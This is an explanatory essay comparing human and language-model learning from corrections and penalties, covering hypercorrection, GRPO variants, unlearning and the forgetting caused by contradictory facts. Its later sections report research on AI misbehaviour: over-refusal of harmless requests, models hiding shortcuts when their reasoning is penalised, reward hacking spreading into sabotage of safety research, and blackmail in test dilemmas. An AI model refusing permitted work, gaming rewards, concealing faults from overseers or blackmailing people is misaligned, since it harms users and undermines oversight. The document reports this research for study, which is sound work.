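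Many confident errors are misconceptions that people bring to a lesson, such as the idea that changes in the Earth's distance from the Sun cause the seasons. A standard textbook passage gives the correct explanation and leaves readers to notice that it conflicts with what they believe. A refutation text states the misconception, says it is false and explains why.

van Loon, Dunlosky and colleagues (2015), in *Refutations in science texts lead to hypercorrection of misconceptions*, compared the two kinds of text. Readers corrected more of their confident misconceptions after reading refutations than after reading standard texts, but the refutations gave no such advantage for misconceptions they held with little confidence. This fits the surprise explanation, since a refutation makes it hard to miss the conflict. It also fits the results of Iwaki and colleagues, because a refutation puts the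 error and the right answer side by side.

A developer who fine-tunes a model on refutation texts should mask the sentence that states the misconception, as with other mistakes in training text. A user who asks about the seasons wants the true explanation, and the model should be able to give it without stating the false one first.

### One correction in a model

A confident error produces a larger weight update than a hesitant one, because a correction raises the right answer's logit in proportion to 1 minus its probability and lowers each other answer's logit in proportion to that answer's probability. This looks rather like hypercorrection, though a weight update involves neither curiosity nor a memory of the mistake.

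But a confident error also needs a larger total correction. The table compares two questions, each with three possible one-token answers. The gap is the wrong answer's logit minus the right answer's, so the model favours the right answer over the wrong one once the gap falls below zero. Each update has a step size of 1.

| | Confident error | Hesitant error |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities before (wrong, right, other) | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 |
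| Gap before | 2.89 | 0.29 |
| Amount by which a correction closes the gap | 1.85 | 1.10 |
| Probabilities after a correction | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.24, 0.55, 0.20 |
| Amount by which a penalty closes the gap | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Probabilities after a penalty | 0.89, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.21, 0.39, 0.39 |

The correction pushes the confident error 1.7 times as hard as the hesitant one, but the gap between the confident error and the right answer is ten times as wide. One correction is enough to make the right answer more likely than the hesitant error, but the confident error would need a second.

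This is a toy calculation. In real training, steps are far smaller, answers are longer, and the logits move only through weights that many answers share. Smaller steps don't change the order, though. In the same example, the confident error needs about seven times as many small steps before the right answer overtakes it. Each step narrows the gap between the two answers' logits by at most twice the step size, but the gap has no upper limit. It is 5.3 when the wrong answer has a probability of 0.99 and the right one 0.005.

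Penalties do much worse on the confident error. A penalty lowers the wrong answer's logit by 1 minus its probability, which is only 0.10 here. It would take nine penalties to bring the wrong answer below the right one, which would then only be level with the other wrong answer. A model trained on its own errors receives more penalties for the confident error because it produces it more often. However, it does so only 2.25 times as often as the hesitant one (0.90 against 0.40), and each penalty closes the gap by a sixth as much.

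A developer who knows the right answer should correct a confident error by training the model on that answer rather than relying on a penalty, and should expect to repeat the correction. Sampling the model's answers afterwards will show whether the right one is now the most common. Checking the supplied answer before training also helps, because the model's confident answer may be the right one.

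### When a model's hesitant errors could be harder to fix

The example seems to rule out hypercorrection in a model only because it gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 in the hesitant case. A hesitant model might instead spread its probability over thousands of names, giving 0.10 to its top wrong answer and 0.0001 to the right one. The gap would then be 6.9, and one correction would narrow it by only 1.1. The confident error, with a gap of 2.89, would be much easier to fix.

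This resembles the prior-knowledge explanation of hypercorrection. If a model's confident errors are mostly on familiar subjects, where the right answer is its second choice, and its hesitant errors are mostly on obscure ones, it could correct the confident errors sooner. The calculation depends on how probable the right answer is compared with the wrong one, so the model's confidence would not be the cause, and perhaps it isn't in people either.

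One difference between human and model confidence makes the human result harder to reproduce. A person can be sure the answer is Glasgow and still have Edinburgh close to mind, because high confidence in one answer doesn't limit how easily another comes to mind. A model's probabilities must sum to 1, so if it gives Glasgow 0.90, it has at most 0.10 left for Edinburgh.

A model's probability may be more like the strength of an association than like a person's confidence rating, and people find strong associations hard to unlearn. *Unlearning Incorrect Associations in Word Learning* is a useful contrast with the trivia experiments. It varied how often learners had met each wrong pairing of a word and a meaning, then used eye-tracking to follow those wrong links. Weak links faded quickly, but strong ones remained even after the learners' answers were about as accurate as they could get, so a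 correct answer doesn't prove that the old association has gone.

### Penalising some errors harder

GRPO gives every wrong attempt at a problem the same negative advantage when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. In *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) argue that this lets some errors become entrenched. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, a substantial share of wrong solutions became more probable than under the reference model, which is the model before this training. These solutions take up probability that could have gone to other lines of reasoning.

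Their method, ACE, multiplies the penalty on each wrong attempt by a factor that depends on this growth:

$$A_i^{\text{ACE}} = A_i \left(1 + \alpha \log(1 + e^{c_i})\right), \qquad c_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Here $A_i$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage of the wrong attempt $y_i$ at problem $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the reference model, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect (1 in the main experiments). Right attempts keep their usual advantage. If a wrong attempt is as probable as it was under the reference model, $c_i$ is 0 and its penalty is multiplied by 1.69. At $c_i = 2$ the factor is 3.13, and at $c_i = -3$, when the attempt has already become less probable, it is 1.05.

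Xu and colleagues tested ACE on 500 problems from the MATH dataset. The table gives the percentage that each model solved on one try and within 32 tries:

| Model | Untrained, 1 try | Untrained, 32 tries | GRPO, 1 try | GRPO, 32 tries | ACE with GRPO, 1 try | ACE with GRPO, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.0 | 93.5 | 73.4 | 91.3 | 74.2 | 94.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 60.2 | 90.6 | 69.4 | 88.6 | 70.1 | 91.1 |
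| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.1 | 84.8 | 52.9 | 79.3 | 54.1 | 81.5 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 3-point gain within 32 tries is well outside the variation between five training runs, but the 0.8-point gain on one try isn't. At 32 tries, both Qwen models scored slightly above their untrained versions, whereas the Llama model recovered less than half of what it had lost under GRPO. ACE added less to DAPO, which already does more to preserve varied answers. With DAPO, ACE raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 94.6 to 96.1 per cent within 32 tries.

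These results don't show that confident errors need stronger correction, despite the paper's title, because ACE defines "confidence" as how much an error's probability has grown during training, not how probable the error is. A wrong answer that had a probability of 0.90 before training and still has it counts as unchanged, while one that has risen from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as overconfident, although the model hardly ever gives it. ACE therefore gives no special treatment to the errors most like a person's firm misconceptions, which the model acquired before reinforcement learning began.

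Xu and colleagues found that a smaller share of wrong attempts had grown in probability under ACE than under GRPO at every checkpoint. But they didn't follow particular errors to see whether the model corrected them. Pass@k can't show this either, because a model may find a right answer within 32 tries while still giving the same wrong one most of the time.

ACE may also distinguish little between errors in practice. The experiments average $c_i$ per token by dividing it by the number of tokens in the solution. If each token of a wrong solution has become about 10 per cent more probable, $c_i$ is roughly 0.1 and the factor is 1.74, barely more than the 1.69 for an unchanged solution. For $c_i$ to reach 2, where the factor is 3.13, tokens would have to become about seven times as probable on average, which is impossible for any token that started with a probability above 0.14.

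Much of the benefit could therefore come from penalising all wrong attempts about 1.7 times as hard. That would fit the results of Zhu and colleagues, who improved Pass@k by giving rewards less weight than penalties. It probably isn't the whole explanation, since a version of ACE that raised the penalty only when an error had become more likely still reached 93.1 per cent within 32 tries. Comparing ACE with a version of GRPO that makes every penalty 1.69 times its usual size would help to separate the two effects.

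Even a penalty that grows with confidence is weak against a firmly held error. Suppose the error in the earlier example had a probability of 0.30 under the reference model and has since risen to 0.90. For a single token, ACE would multiply the penalty by 2.39, so one penalty would close the gap by 0.36 instead of 0.15, whereas a correction closes it by 1.85.

### Asking the model how sure it is

A developer can also ask a model to rate its own confidence, as psychologists do with people. This is simpler than computing the probability of every answer, but the rating may be only weakly related to whether the model is right.

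In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested six open models on their memory of a conversation. The models saw some complete word pairs and supplied the second word of others. Later in the same conversation, they judged whether each second word had come from the user or from themselves, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. In half of the conditions, they received feedback after each judgement, but their weights never changed.

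Feedback lowered the models' stated confidence, reducing the odds of a higher rating by about 14 per cent. But across 72,000 judgements, stated confidence was not reliably related to whether the judgement was right, once Ranjan and colleagues controlled for the other factors. It depended far more on which model was judging. Feedback also made the models better at recognising their own words (from 38 to 57 per cent) and worse at recognising the user's (from 76 to 57 per cent). So the lower confidence didn't mean the models had learned which of their judgements to doubt.

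Stated confidence is sometimes more informative than this. In a simpler version of the task, with no delay before the question, the models were more confident when they were right. People's confidence was also a fair guide to accuracy in Butterfield and Metcalfe's experiments, with a gamma of 0.63. A developer who plans to correct confident errors more strongly should first check that their measure of confidence predicts accuracy on the task.

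### A direct test

There appears to be no published test of hypercorrection in a language model. The closest work concerns models that try to fix their own answers without feedback. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors this way than stronger models do, perhaps because the errors that remain in a strong model run deeper. That compares models with each other, whereas hypercorrection compares the confident and hesitant errors of a single learner after it has received the right answer. (Research on how slowly models learn facts that contradict what they already know is also relevant, and a later section covers it.)

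A direct test would take fairly little compute. A developer could collect several thousand questions that a model gets wrong, record the probabilities it assigns to its wrong answer and to the right one, and fine-tune it briefly on the corrections. Retesting the model on the same questions, without the corrections in the prompt, would show whether the training had fixed more of the confident errors or the hesitant ones.

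The developer should then compare errors for which the right answer started out equally probable. In the toy calculation, the more confident of two such errors is harder to fix. If the right answer starts at 0.05, one correction leaves a gap of 1.04 when the wrong answer started at 0.90, but 0.24 when it started at 0.20. If a model fixed confident errors more often than unconfident ones overall, but less often in the matched comparison, its hypercorrection would come from what it already knew. If it still fixed them more often after matching, the cause would have to be something the toy calculation leaves out, such as the way answers share weights.

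## Side effects of punishment

A child who is slapped for drawing on the wall may stop doing it, but may also learn to hide the crayons or give up drawing altogether. Penalties can have similar side effects in a language model, but the causes must be different because a weight update involves no fear or pain.

### Lying in two schools

In 2011, Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee compared three- and four-year-olds at two private schools in the same West African neighbourhood. At one school, teachers routinely beat children with a stick, slapped their heads or pinched them in public, even for forgetting a pencil, according to the University of Toronto press release *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011). At the other, teachers used time-outs and scolding, and sent children to the principal for serious offences.

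Each child played a guessing game with an experimenter, who told the child not to peek at a toy and then left the room. Most children at both schools peeked. When the experimenter came back and asked about it, 94 per cent of the peekers from the punitive school lied, compared with 54 per cent of those from the other school, according to a summary by Church for the University of Florida. The experimenter then asked what the toy was, a question that can expose a young liar. Liars from the punitive school were better at giving a wrong answer on purpose or pretending not to know. They kept up the lie about as well as six- and seven-year-olds had in earlier studies.

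The difference is large, but it comes from only two schools. Parents chose the schools, and those who accepted the stick there may also have used it at home. The schools may have differed in other ways too, such as how teachers talked about honesty. Lee says in the press release that corporal punishment "actually improves their lying skills", but a comparison without random assignment can't establish that. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* (Prodan, Moldovan and colleagues, 2022) found that 9- to 11-year-olds with rejecting parents were more likely to lie. That is consistent with the school comparison, but it is also only a correlation.

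Lee suggests that harsh punishment gives children a stronger motive to find any way to cope, and that lying is one that works. On this account, the child wants to avoid pain and understands that the adult doesn't know what happened.

### Penalties on what the developer can see

A language model can come to conceal its faults without any motive to hide them or understanding that it is doing so. Penalizing a piece of text makes the model less likely to write it and more likely to write something else. If a developer notices a fault only when the model mentions it, the penalized text always includes the mention. One alternative is text with the same fault but no mention of it, so the penalty can make admissions rarer without making faults rarer.

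When a small training run accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning, the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

Developers who read a model's reasoning to look for misconduct should therefore exclude that reasoning from the score and base penalties on a separate check of what the model did. With both people and models, a teacher can punish only known offences, and confessions are one way to learn of them.

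### Avoidance that spreads

In 1920, John Watson and Rosalie Rayner made a baby afraid of a white rat by striking a steel bar behind his head when he reached for it. The baby later also shrank from a rabbit, a dog and a fur coat. The experiment is well known, but it tested only one baby, so it is weak evidence. Lissek and colleagues measured the spread of fear more carefully in 2010 by showing people rings of different sizes, one of which sometimes came with an electric shock. People startled most at that ring and less at rings that looked less like it. In people with panic disorder, the fear spread further, to rings that looked less similar.

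Avoidance also tends to last. Someone who crosses the road to avoid every dog after being bitten by one gets few chances to learn that most dogs are harmless.

The most likely counterpart in a language model is refusing harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Röttger and colleagues tested for this in *XSTest* (2023) with 250 safe questions, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, refused 38 per cent of them outright and another 22 per cent in part. Other models of the time refused far fewer. These figures show how far refusal can spread, but they are three years old and are weak evidence about current models. A developer needs to test their own model with harmless questions that look dangerous and measure how many it refuses.

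Over-refusal comes partly from penalties and partly from training on examples of refusing. In either case, an update that makes a model refuse to help kill a person may also affect its answer about killing a computer process, because the same weights produce both answers.

Unnecessary refusals can persist for much the same reason as unnecessary avoidance. Suppose a model answers a harmless question only 2 per cent of the time and refuses otherwise. With GRPO, about 85 per cent of groups of eight attempts would contain only refusals, and if these all get the same score, they produce no update. Training on supplied answers avoids this problem, so a developer can pair dangerous requests with similarly worded harmless ones, and supply refusals for the first and helpful answers for the second.

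### Learning less from being wrong

Punishment might also make people stop paying attention. In *Not Learning From Failure* (2019), Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach tested whether failure alone has this effect, in five experiments with 1,674 people. Every question had two possible answers, so people could identify the right one whether they were told "right" or "wrong". Yet those told they were wrong did worse on a later test and remembered fewer of the answers they had chosen. In one experiment, which Eskreis-Winkler recounts in *Oops!*, more than 300 telemarketers took a quiz on customer service.

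Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach think that people stop paying attention when they fail because failure threatens their self-esteem. Their evidence is that people learned as much from others' failures as from others' successes.

Much of the later debate concerns one of their tasks, in which people guess the meanings of symbols in an invented script, such as which of two symbols stands for an animal. Whatever people chose, the experimenters told some that all three of their guesses were right and others that all three were wrong. The test then reversed the questions, for example by asking which symbol stood for a non-living object.

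In *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing* (2021), Keith, Horvath and colleagues repeated this task in two preregistered experiments with 520 adults. Under the original conditions, people told they were wrong scored 1.23 standard deviations lower in the first experiment and 0.71 lower in the second.

In their first experiment, Keith and colleagues also told some people that they would start with two dollars and lose 50 cents for each wrong answer on the test, instead of earning 50 cents for each right one. The payment was the same, but the gap between success and failure shrank to 0.26, which could be due to chance. This seems to be partly because people who had been told they were right did worse under this wording. In the second experiment, showing people the right answer after the verdict reduced the gap from 0.71 to 0.31. That reduction could be due to chance (p =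 0.084), so it is too early to conclude that a correction removes the effect.

Gök and Fyfe ran six more preregistered experiments with 1,306 people (*Learning from failure*, 2024). They found the same disadvantage after failure, and it made no difference whether the message referred to "your answer" or "the answer". This weakens the self-esteem explanation, because a less personal message should be less threatening. In the last experiment, the answers followed a rule, and people received a brief lesson on it after the feedback. The disadvantage disappeared, and in some conditions people who had failed learned new material better than those who had succeeded.

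### Consistent answers and self-esteem

People might also score lower after failure without learning any less. *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* points out that the scoring favours people who ignore the feedback after a success. Suppose someone guesses that symbol A means an animal, ignores the feedback, and later chooses B as the non-living object to be consistent. That choice is correct if the first guess was right and incorrect if it was wrong.

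For example, suppose 20 per cent of people learn from either verdict, and 70 per cent of the others answer consistently with their first guess. The average score would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76 per cent after success and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44 per cent after failure, although both groups learned the same amount. The commentary also reports an experiment that produced the usual difference without any feedback.

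Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach argue in *Reply to "A Tendency to Answer Consistently"* that consistency explains the results in some versions of the task but not in the original. Their finding about other people's failures doesn't rule out consistency, because someone who only watches has no earlier guess to be consistent with. In *You Think Failure Is Hard?* they add to the emotional explanation a cognitive one, that failure gives less direct information than success. Someone who hears "wrong" has to work out that the other answer was right. On this task, people reliably score lower after failure, but the role of self-esteem is still uncertain.

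Threatened self-esteem has no established equivalent in a weight update. Suppose a question has two one-token answers, and the model gives its chosen answer a probability of $q$. A reward of 1 raises that answer's logit by $1-q$ and lowers the other's by the same amount, which shifts the gap between them by $2(1-q)$ in favor of the chosen answer. A penalty of the same size shifts the gap equally far in the other direction. A developer has no reason to soften a penalty to protect the model's self-esteem.

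### Training that welcomes errors

If people do learn less because failure feels threatening, one remedy is to make it less threatening, as error management training tries to do. In a course on a computer program, for instance, learners get basic information and then difficult tasks with little guidance. The trainer tells them to expect mistakes and repeats slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!"

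*Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. Most compared error management training with step-by-step instruction designed to prevent errors, and others compared it with exploration without encouragement to make errors. Error management training had an average advantage of 0.44 standard deviations. The advantage rose to 0.80 on tasks structured differently from those in training, which required learners to adapt what they knew. Both the exploration and the encouragement seemed to contribute.

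The results varied a lot. In a study of electronic searching, learners given step-by-step instruction did better by about 0.75 standard deviations, and in a study of decision-making, a group told to avoid errors did better by 0.50. One possible reason for the variation is that the trainer doesn't point out mistakes, so learners benefit only when the task itself makes a mistake obvious.

In an earlier study, Keith and Frese found that the training helps people control their frustration and makes them plan and check their work more. A model has no frustration to control, but it can learn to check its work, as R1-Zero did during reinforcement learning. Telling a model that mistakes are welcome has no obvious benefit of the same kind, but instructions during training can still affect what it learns, as experiments on reward hacking show.

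### Permission to cheat during training

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by passing a program's tests without solving the problem. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when training rewards this. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to hack coding tasks also began to behave badly elsewhere, for instance by sabotaging safety research. Researchers call this spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to others *emergent misalignment*. It largely disappeared when the prompt during training described hacking as acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, although the models still hacked.

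The usual explanation is that models learn to associate reward hacking with bad character from their pretraining text. Rewarding a forbidden hack therefore also strengthens other behaviour associated with bad character. If the prompt allows the hack, the model can get the reward while following instructions.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Models that learned to hack with inoculation prompts scored about the same on tests of misconduct as models that never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the prompts in another replication, so the technique may not work for every model or setting.

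They then tried to give the model the same idea before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses in tests. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of hacking, defended that view in debates and approved of its own hacks. But when it learned to hack without an inoculation prompt, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without the documents. So a model can say that an act is acceptable and still generalise from it as if it were not.

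Training on documents did work when they linked hacking to something new. Models trained on documents that connected hacking with particular ethical views also expressed those views once they learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that this kind of training can add a new association more easily than it can override an existing one.

Inoculation prompts can also leave misconduct that standard tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful examples, such as insecure code, with prompts that made the behaviour seem acceptable. The models behaved well on ordinary questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even if the new prompt meant the opposite. The problem was smaller but persisted when the models were trained on their own outputs or when the examples included reasoning.

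Diluting the bad examples had a similar result. When 20 per cent of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code and the rest were good conversations, it gave misaligned answers to 22.3 per cent of questions if the prompt asked for a coding format. Without that request, the figure was below 0.4 per cent. Tests for side effects should therefore include prompts that resemble the training data.

These experiments rewarded or demonstrated bad behaviour rather than penalising it. They show that the context of an act can change what a model generalises from it, but they don't show that explaining a penalty in the prompt reduces its harm.

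### Reasons as well as examples of good conduct

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested explanations more directly. They wanted to reduce misconduct in fictional dilemmas where an AI could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples. In the first, the assistant faced similar dilemmas and behaved well. In the second, it also tended to discuss the ethical reasons for its choice. In a third, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice.

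| Examples used in training | Size, in tokens | Misconduct in tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct | about 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Good conduct with reasons, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to a user | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice produced the most impressive result, because the advice differed most from the tests and the training took far fewer examples. The model trained on it also did best on a broader assessment of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests could reduce misconduct on the tests without reducing it in other situations.

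It is less clear that the reasons caused the improvement. While preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, Anthropic's written account of how its models should behave. Without this rewriting, misconduct was 19 per cent. The original answers presumably contained reasons too, so the quality of the judgement in an answer probably matters at least as much as whether it includes an explanation.

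In one test, documents about the constitution combined with stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a related study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Models followed their intended values better in unfamiliar situations when they read explanations of those values before learning specific behaviours. These results don't necessarily conflict with the failure of Jose and Stastny's documents, because those documents contradicted what the model had already learned about cheating, while Anthropic's supported the behaviour that later training encouraged.

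Research on children offers limited support for giving reasons. Talwar later repeated the peeking game with 372 children, 251 of whom peeked, according to McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn't work*. Pacific Standard's *Yes, Mom and Dad, I Lied Sometimes* reports that appeals to honesty, either as the right thing to do or as a way to please the adult, worked better than a focus on punishment. Talwar told Trum, a writer for McGill's newspaper, that reasons help children adopt moral standards as their own, while stressing punishment may bring only immediate compliance.

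The experiment doesn't establish much, because it measured whether children told the truth shortly afterwards, not whether they became more honest, and wanting to please an adult isn't much of a moral reason. Talwar and Lee's comparison of two schools doesn't help here either, because the schools were known to differ in how harshly teachers punished, not in how well they explained the rules.

The evidence for giving a model reasons therefore comes mainly from the experiments with models. A developer who tries this should test the model in situations unlike those in training, because a model that behaves well in familiar dilemmas can still misbehave elsewhere.

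## Whether a correction lasts and what else it changes

A learner who gives the right answer straight after a correction may go back to the old wrong one a week later. A correction can also change answers that nobody meant to change, especially in a language model, where the same weights produce every answer. A single test right after the correction will miss both problems.

### Confident errors a week later

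In *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, Andrew Butler, Lisa Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh studied how long corrections last. According to Duke University's *New Insights Into How to Correct False Knowledge* (2012), they asked 50 students 120 basic science questions, such as what a camel stores in its hump. Students rated their confidence in each answer and then saw the right one. Half answered the questions again six minutes later, and the other half a week later.

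The students who waited six minutes corrected 86 per cent of their errors, and those who waited a week corrected 56 per cent. Both groups corrected confident errors more often than hesitant ones. But when students had forgotten the right answer after a week, they were more likely to repeat their original mistake if they had been confident in it.

Confident errors can be easier to correct and also more likely to return. Suppose a class makes 100 confident errors and 100 hesitant ones, and a week later it has corrected 65 of the confident ones and 50 of the hesitant ones. Students repeat the old answer in 20 of the 35 remaining confident cases and in 10 of the 50 remaining hesitant ones. The confident errors were corrected more often, but they also returned twice as often. A student who only guessed has no firm answer to return to, so if they forget the correction, they will probably guess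 something else or leave a blank.

Butler advises having students practice recalling the right answer, because seeing it once isn't enough for a deeply held error. Metcalfe and Miele (2014), in *Hypercorrection of high confidence errors*, found that an earlier test improved people's later performance and kept their old errors from returning.

### New questions about the same idea

A student may also remember the right answer to one question without being able to use it on another. Nebel's *Confident and Wrong* describes how Corral and Carpenter tested this in a university course in 2022. Before the teaching began, students took a test on the course's main concepts, rated their confidence, and saw each right answer immediately. When they retook the test, they had corrected their confident errors more often than their guesses.

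At the end of the course, the students took a test on the same concepts with some different questions, and the advantage for confident errors had disappeared. The change of questions is a likelier cause than the delay or the teaching in between. The teaching might have helped students most where they had only guessed, but the advantage was also missing in another experiment, in which students answered the new questions straight after the first test.

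Nebel concludes that students learned something they could apply to new questions, rather than just memorising answers. That may be true, but equal scores after confident and hesitant errors don't show it, because the scores would also be equal if students had learned very little from either. This is plausible, since pretests do little to help people learn material they don't cover.

### Why an old response comes back

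Much of what psychologists know about returning responses comes from *extinction*, in which an animal stops responding to a signal that no longer leads to anything. The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats this as unlearning, since each missing reward lowers the signal's weight until nothing is left. Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, reviews the evidence that the old learning survives. The response can return in four ways:

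- Time passes (spontaneous recovery).
- The animal meets the signal in a different place (renewal).
- The animal meets the outcome again without the signal, such as a shock with no tone (reinstatement).
- The signal and the outcome occur together again, and the animal often relearns the response faster than it first learned it (rapid reacquisition).

Renewal can be very strong. Crombag and Shaham trained rats to press a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine, then stopped the drug for 20 sessions, which some of the rats spent in a different chamber. When those rats went back to the original chamber, they pressed about as much as they had when the drug first stopped. More extinction doesn't reliably prevent renewal. In one experiment, rats showed as much renewal after 100 trials without a shock as after 20.

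People show renewal too. In *Reminder Cues Modulate the Renewal Effect in Human Predictive Learning*, participants learned in one setting to stop predicting stomach trouble from a cue, but their predictions of it increased again when the setting changed.

Bouton compares an extinguished signal to an ambiguous word. "Fire!" means one thing in a cinema and another at a shooting range, and a tone that once came with shocks and later without them also has two meanings. The surroundings determine which meaning the animal recalls, and Bouton counts the passage of time as a change of surroundings. Presenting a brief cue from the extinction sessions again just before the test reduces both renewal and spontaneous recovery, which supports this account.

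The Rescorla-Wagner rule can reproduce some of this if the room counts as a cue. Suppose a tone has a weight of 1, and an experimenter presents it without food in a new room with a weight of 0. The animal predicts 1 and gets 0, so both weights fall equally until they sum to 0, with the tone at 0.5 and the room at −0.5. The animal no longer expects food in that room, but the tone keeps half its weight, so some of the response returns elsewhere. But the plain rule has no term for the passage of time, so it can't explain spontaneous recovery. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* uses modified versions of the rule.

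Punished responses return in the same way. According to *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment*, animals that are punished for seeking a reward in one place stop seeking it there, but start again in the place where they first learned to seek it.

Teaching a new response doesn't erase the old one either. In an experiment that Bouton describes, rats learned that a tone meant a shock and then that it meant food. After a few more shocks without the tone, they feared the tone again. A correction is more like this than like extinction, because it supplies a new answer. Someone who has learned that Australia's capital is Canberra may therefore still have "Sydney" in memory, and may go back to it if their memory of the correction fades.

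### Replacing a wrong answer in a model or covering it

A model's weights don't change while it sits unused, so waiting a week before retesting it wouldn't show whether a correction lasts. The closest equivalent of a delay is further training on something else, and the closest equivalent of a new room is a different prompt.

A test of the model's answers can't show whether training removed a wrong answer or only outweighed it. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital gives "Sydney" a logit of 2 and "Canberra" a logit of 1. Training could remove whatever in the weights contributes the 2, or leave it in place and add something that contributes −2. Either way, "Sydney" ends up at 0, and the model answers "Canberra" 73 per cent of the time. But if later training disrupts the addition, "Sydney" returns to 2 and is again the more likely answer.

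Fine-tuning may not remove a model's old answer completely. Each correction changes the model less as the right answer becomes more likely, so training can end once the right answer is more probable than the wrong one.

The best evidence comes from *unlearning*, in which a developer trains a model to stop producing particular content, such as a copyrighted passage or dangerous knowledge. Hu and colleagues had a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, but parts of it came back after fine-tuning on descriptions of the characters. Deeb and Roger found that training on subjects such as chemistry could undo the unlearning of business questions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of this to sentence structure. Training on harmless sentences that are structured like the unlearned ones changes the weights in much the same direction as training on the unlearned text.

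*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation: harmless text on a related topic can strengthen the hidden content more than it strengthens the alternatives. The theory covers only knowledge gained through fine-tuning, but most of what a model knows comes from its original training.

When unlearned content returns after more training, the new text may be partly responsible. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered unlearned content without further training, by changing the model's internal activity as it answered, which is stronger evidence that the content was still there. The recovery also transferred between languages.

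Suppressed knowledge doesn't return every time the prompt changes. *RA$^2$* (2026) tested an unlearning method on Zephyr, a small open model, using multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. The model's accuracy fell from 63.7 to 29.3 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Accuracy was 29.6 per cent when harmless material came before each question. Two older methods held up about as well in this test, so resistance to a change of prompt may be fairly common. However, the test didn't involve further training, which brought content back in the experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Deeb and Roger.

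These unlearning studies show that a model can stop giving an answer without losing the ability to give it. They are only indirect evidence about ordinary corrections, because a correction trains the model to give a different answer instead of only trying to remove the old one, and the new answer may be harder to remove.

### Facts that contradict what a model has learned

Some corrections add a fact the model never had, and others contradict one it has learned. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) found that contradictions can do far more damage to the rest of a model's knowledge than new facts do.

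Researchers trained small models on 2,000 simple facts, such as an actress's mother tongue, and then on 1,000 new ones. With GPT-2 small, the model they studied most, accuracy on the original 2,000 fell only to about 93 per cent. In the main experiment, they then trained the model on statements that contradicted the 1,000 newer facts. Accuracy on the original 2,000 fell to 18 per cent, even though those facts were unrelated to the contradicting statements.

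They also tried contradicting fewer facts. The table shows GPT-2 small's accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, in which all the weights can change:

| Facts contradicted | Unrelated facts | Contradicting facts | Contradicting facts, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 57.6% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 99.8% | 43.4% |
| 1,000 | 18.2% | 99.1% | 44.2% |

The last two columns show why a developer should reword the questions. The model had learned nearly every new statement, but when there were 100 or more statements, it got fewer than half right on reworded questions.

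Clemente and colleagues write that contradicting fewer facts did less damage. This was true of some methods that changed only part of the network, but in ordinary fine-tuning, 10 contradictions did at least as much damage as 1,000. Training a model on the same ten sentences until it knows them might do a lot of damage even if they contradict nothing. The comparison with new facts that contradicted nothing used 1,000 of them, so it doesn't show whether the contradictions caused the damage in the smaller experiments.

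Fine-tuning also took about twice as many passes through the data when the facts contradicted earlier ones. This would be expected, because the new answer has to become more likely than one the model already strongly prefers. The extra training could have caused some of the forgetting, but not all of it. Clemente and colleagues saw similar damage with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, when they used the same settings for contradicting and non-contradicting facts. With LoRA, the models learned fewer of the contradicting facts but still forgot the unrelated ones.

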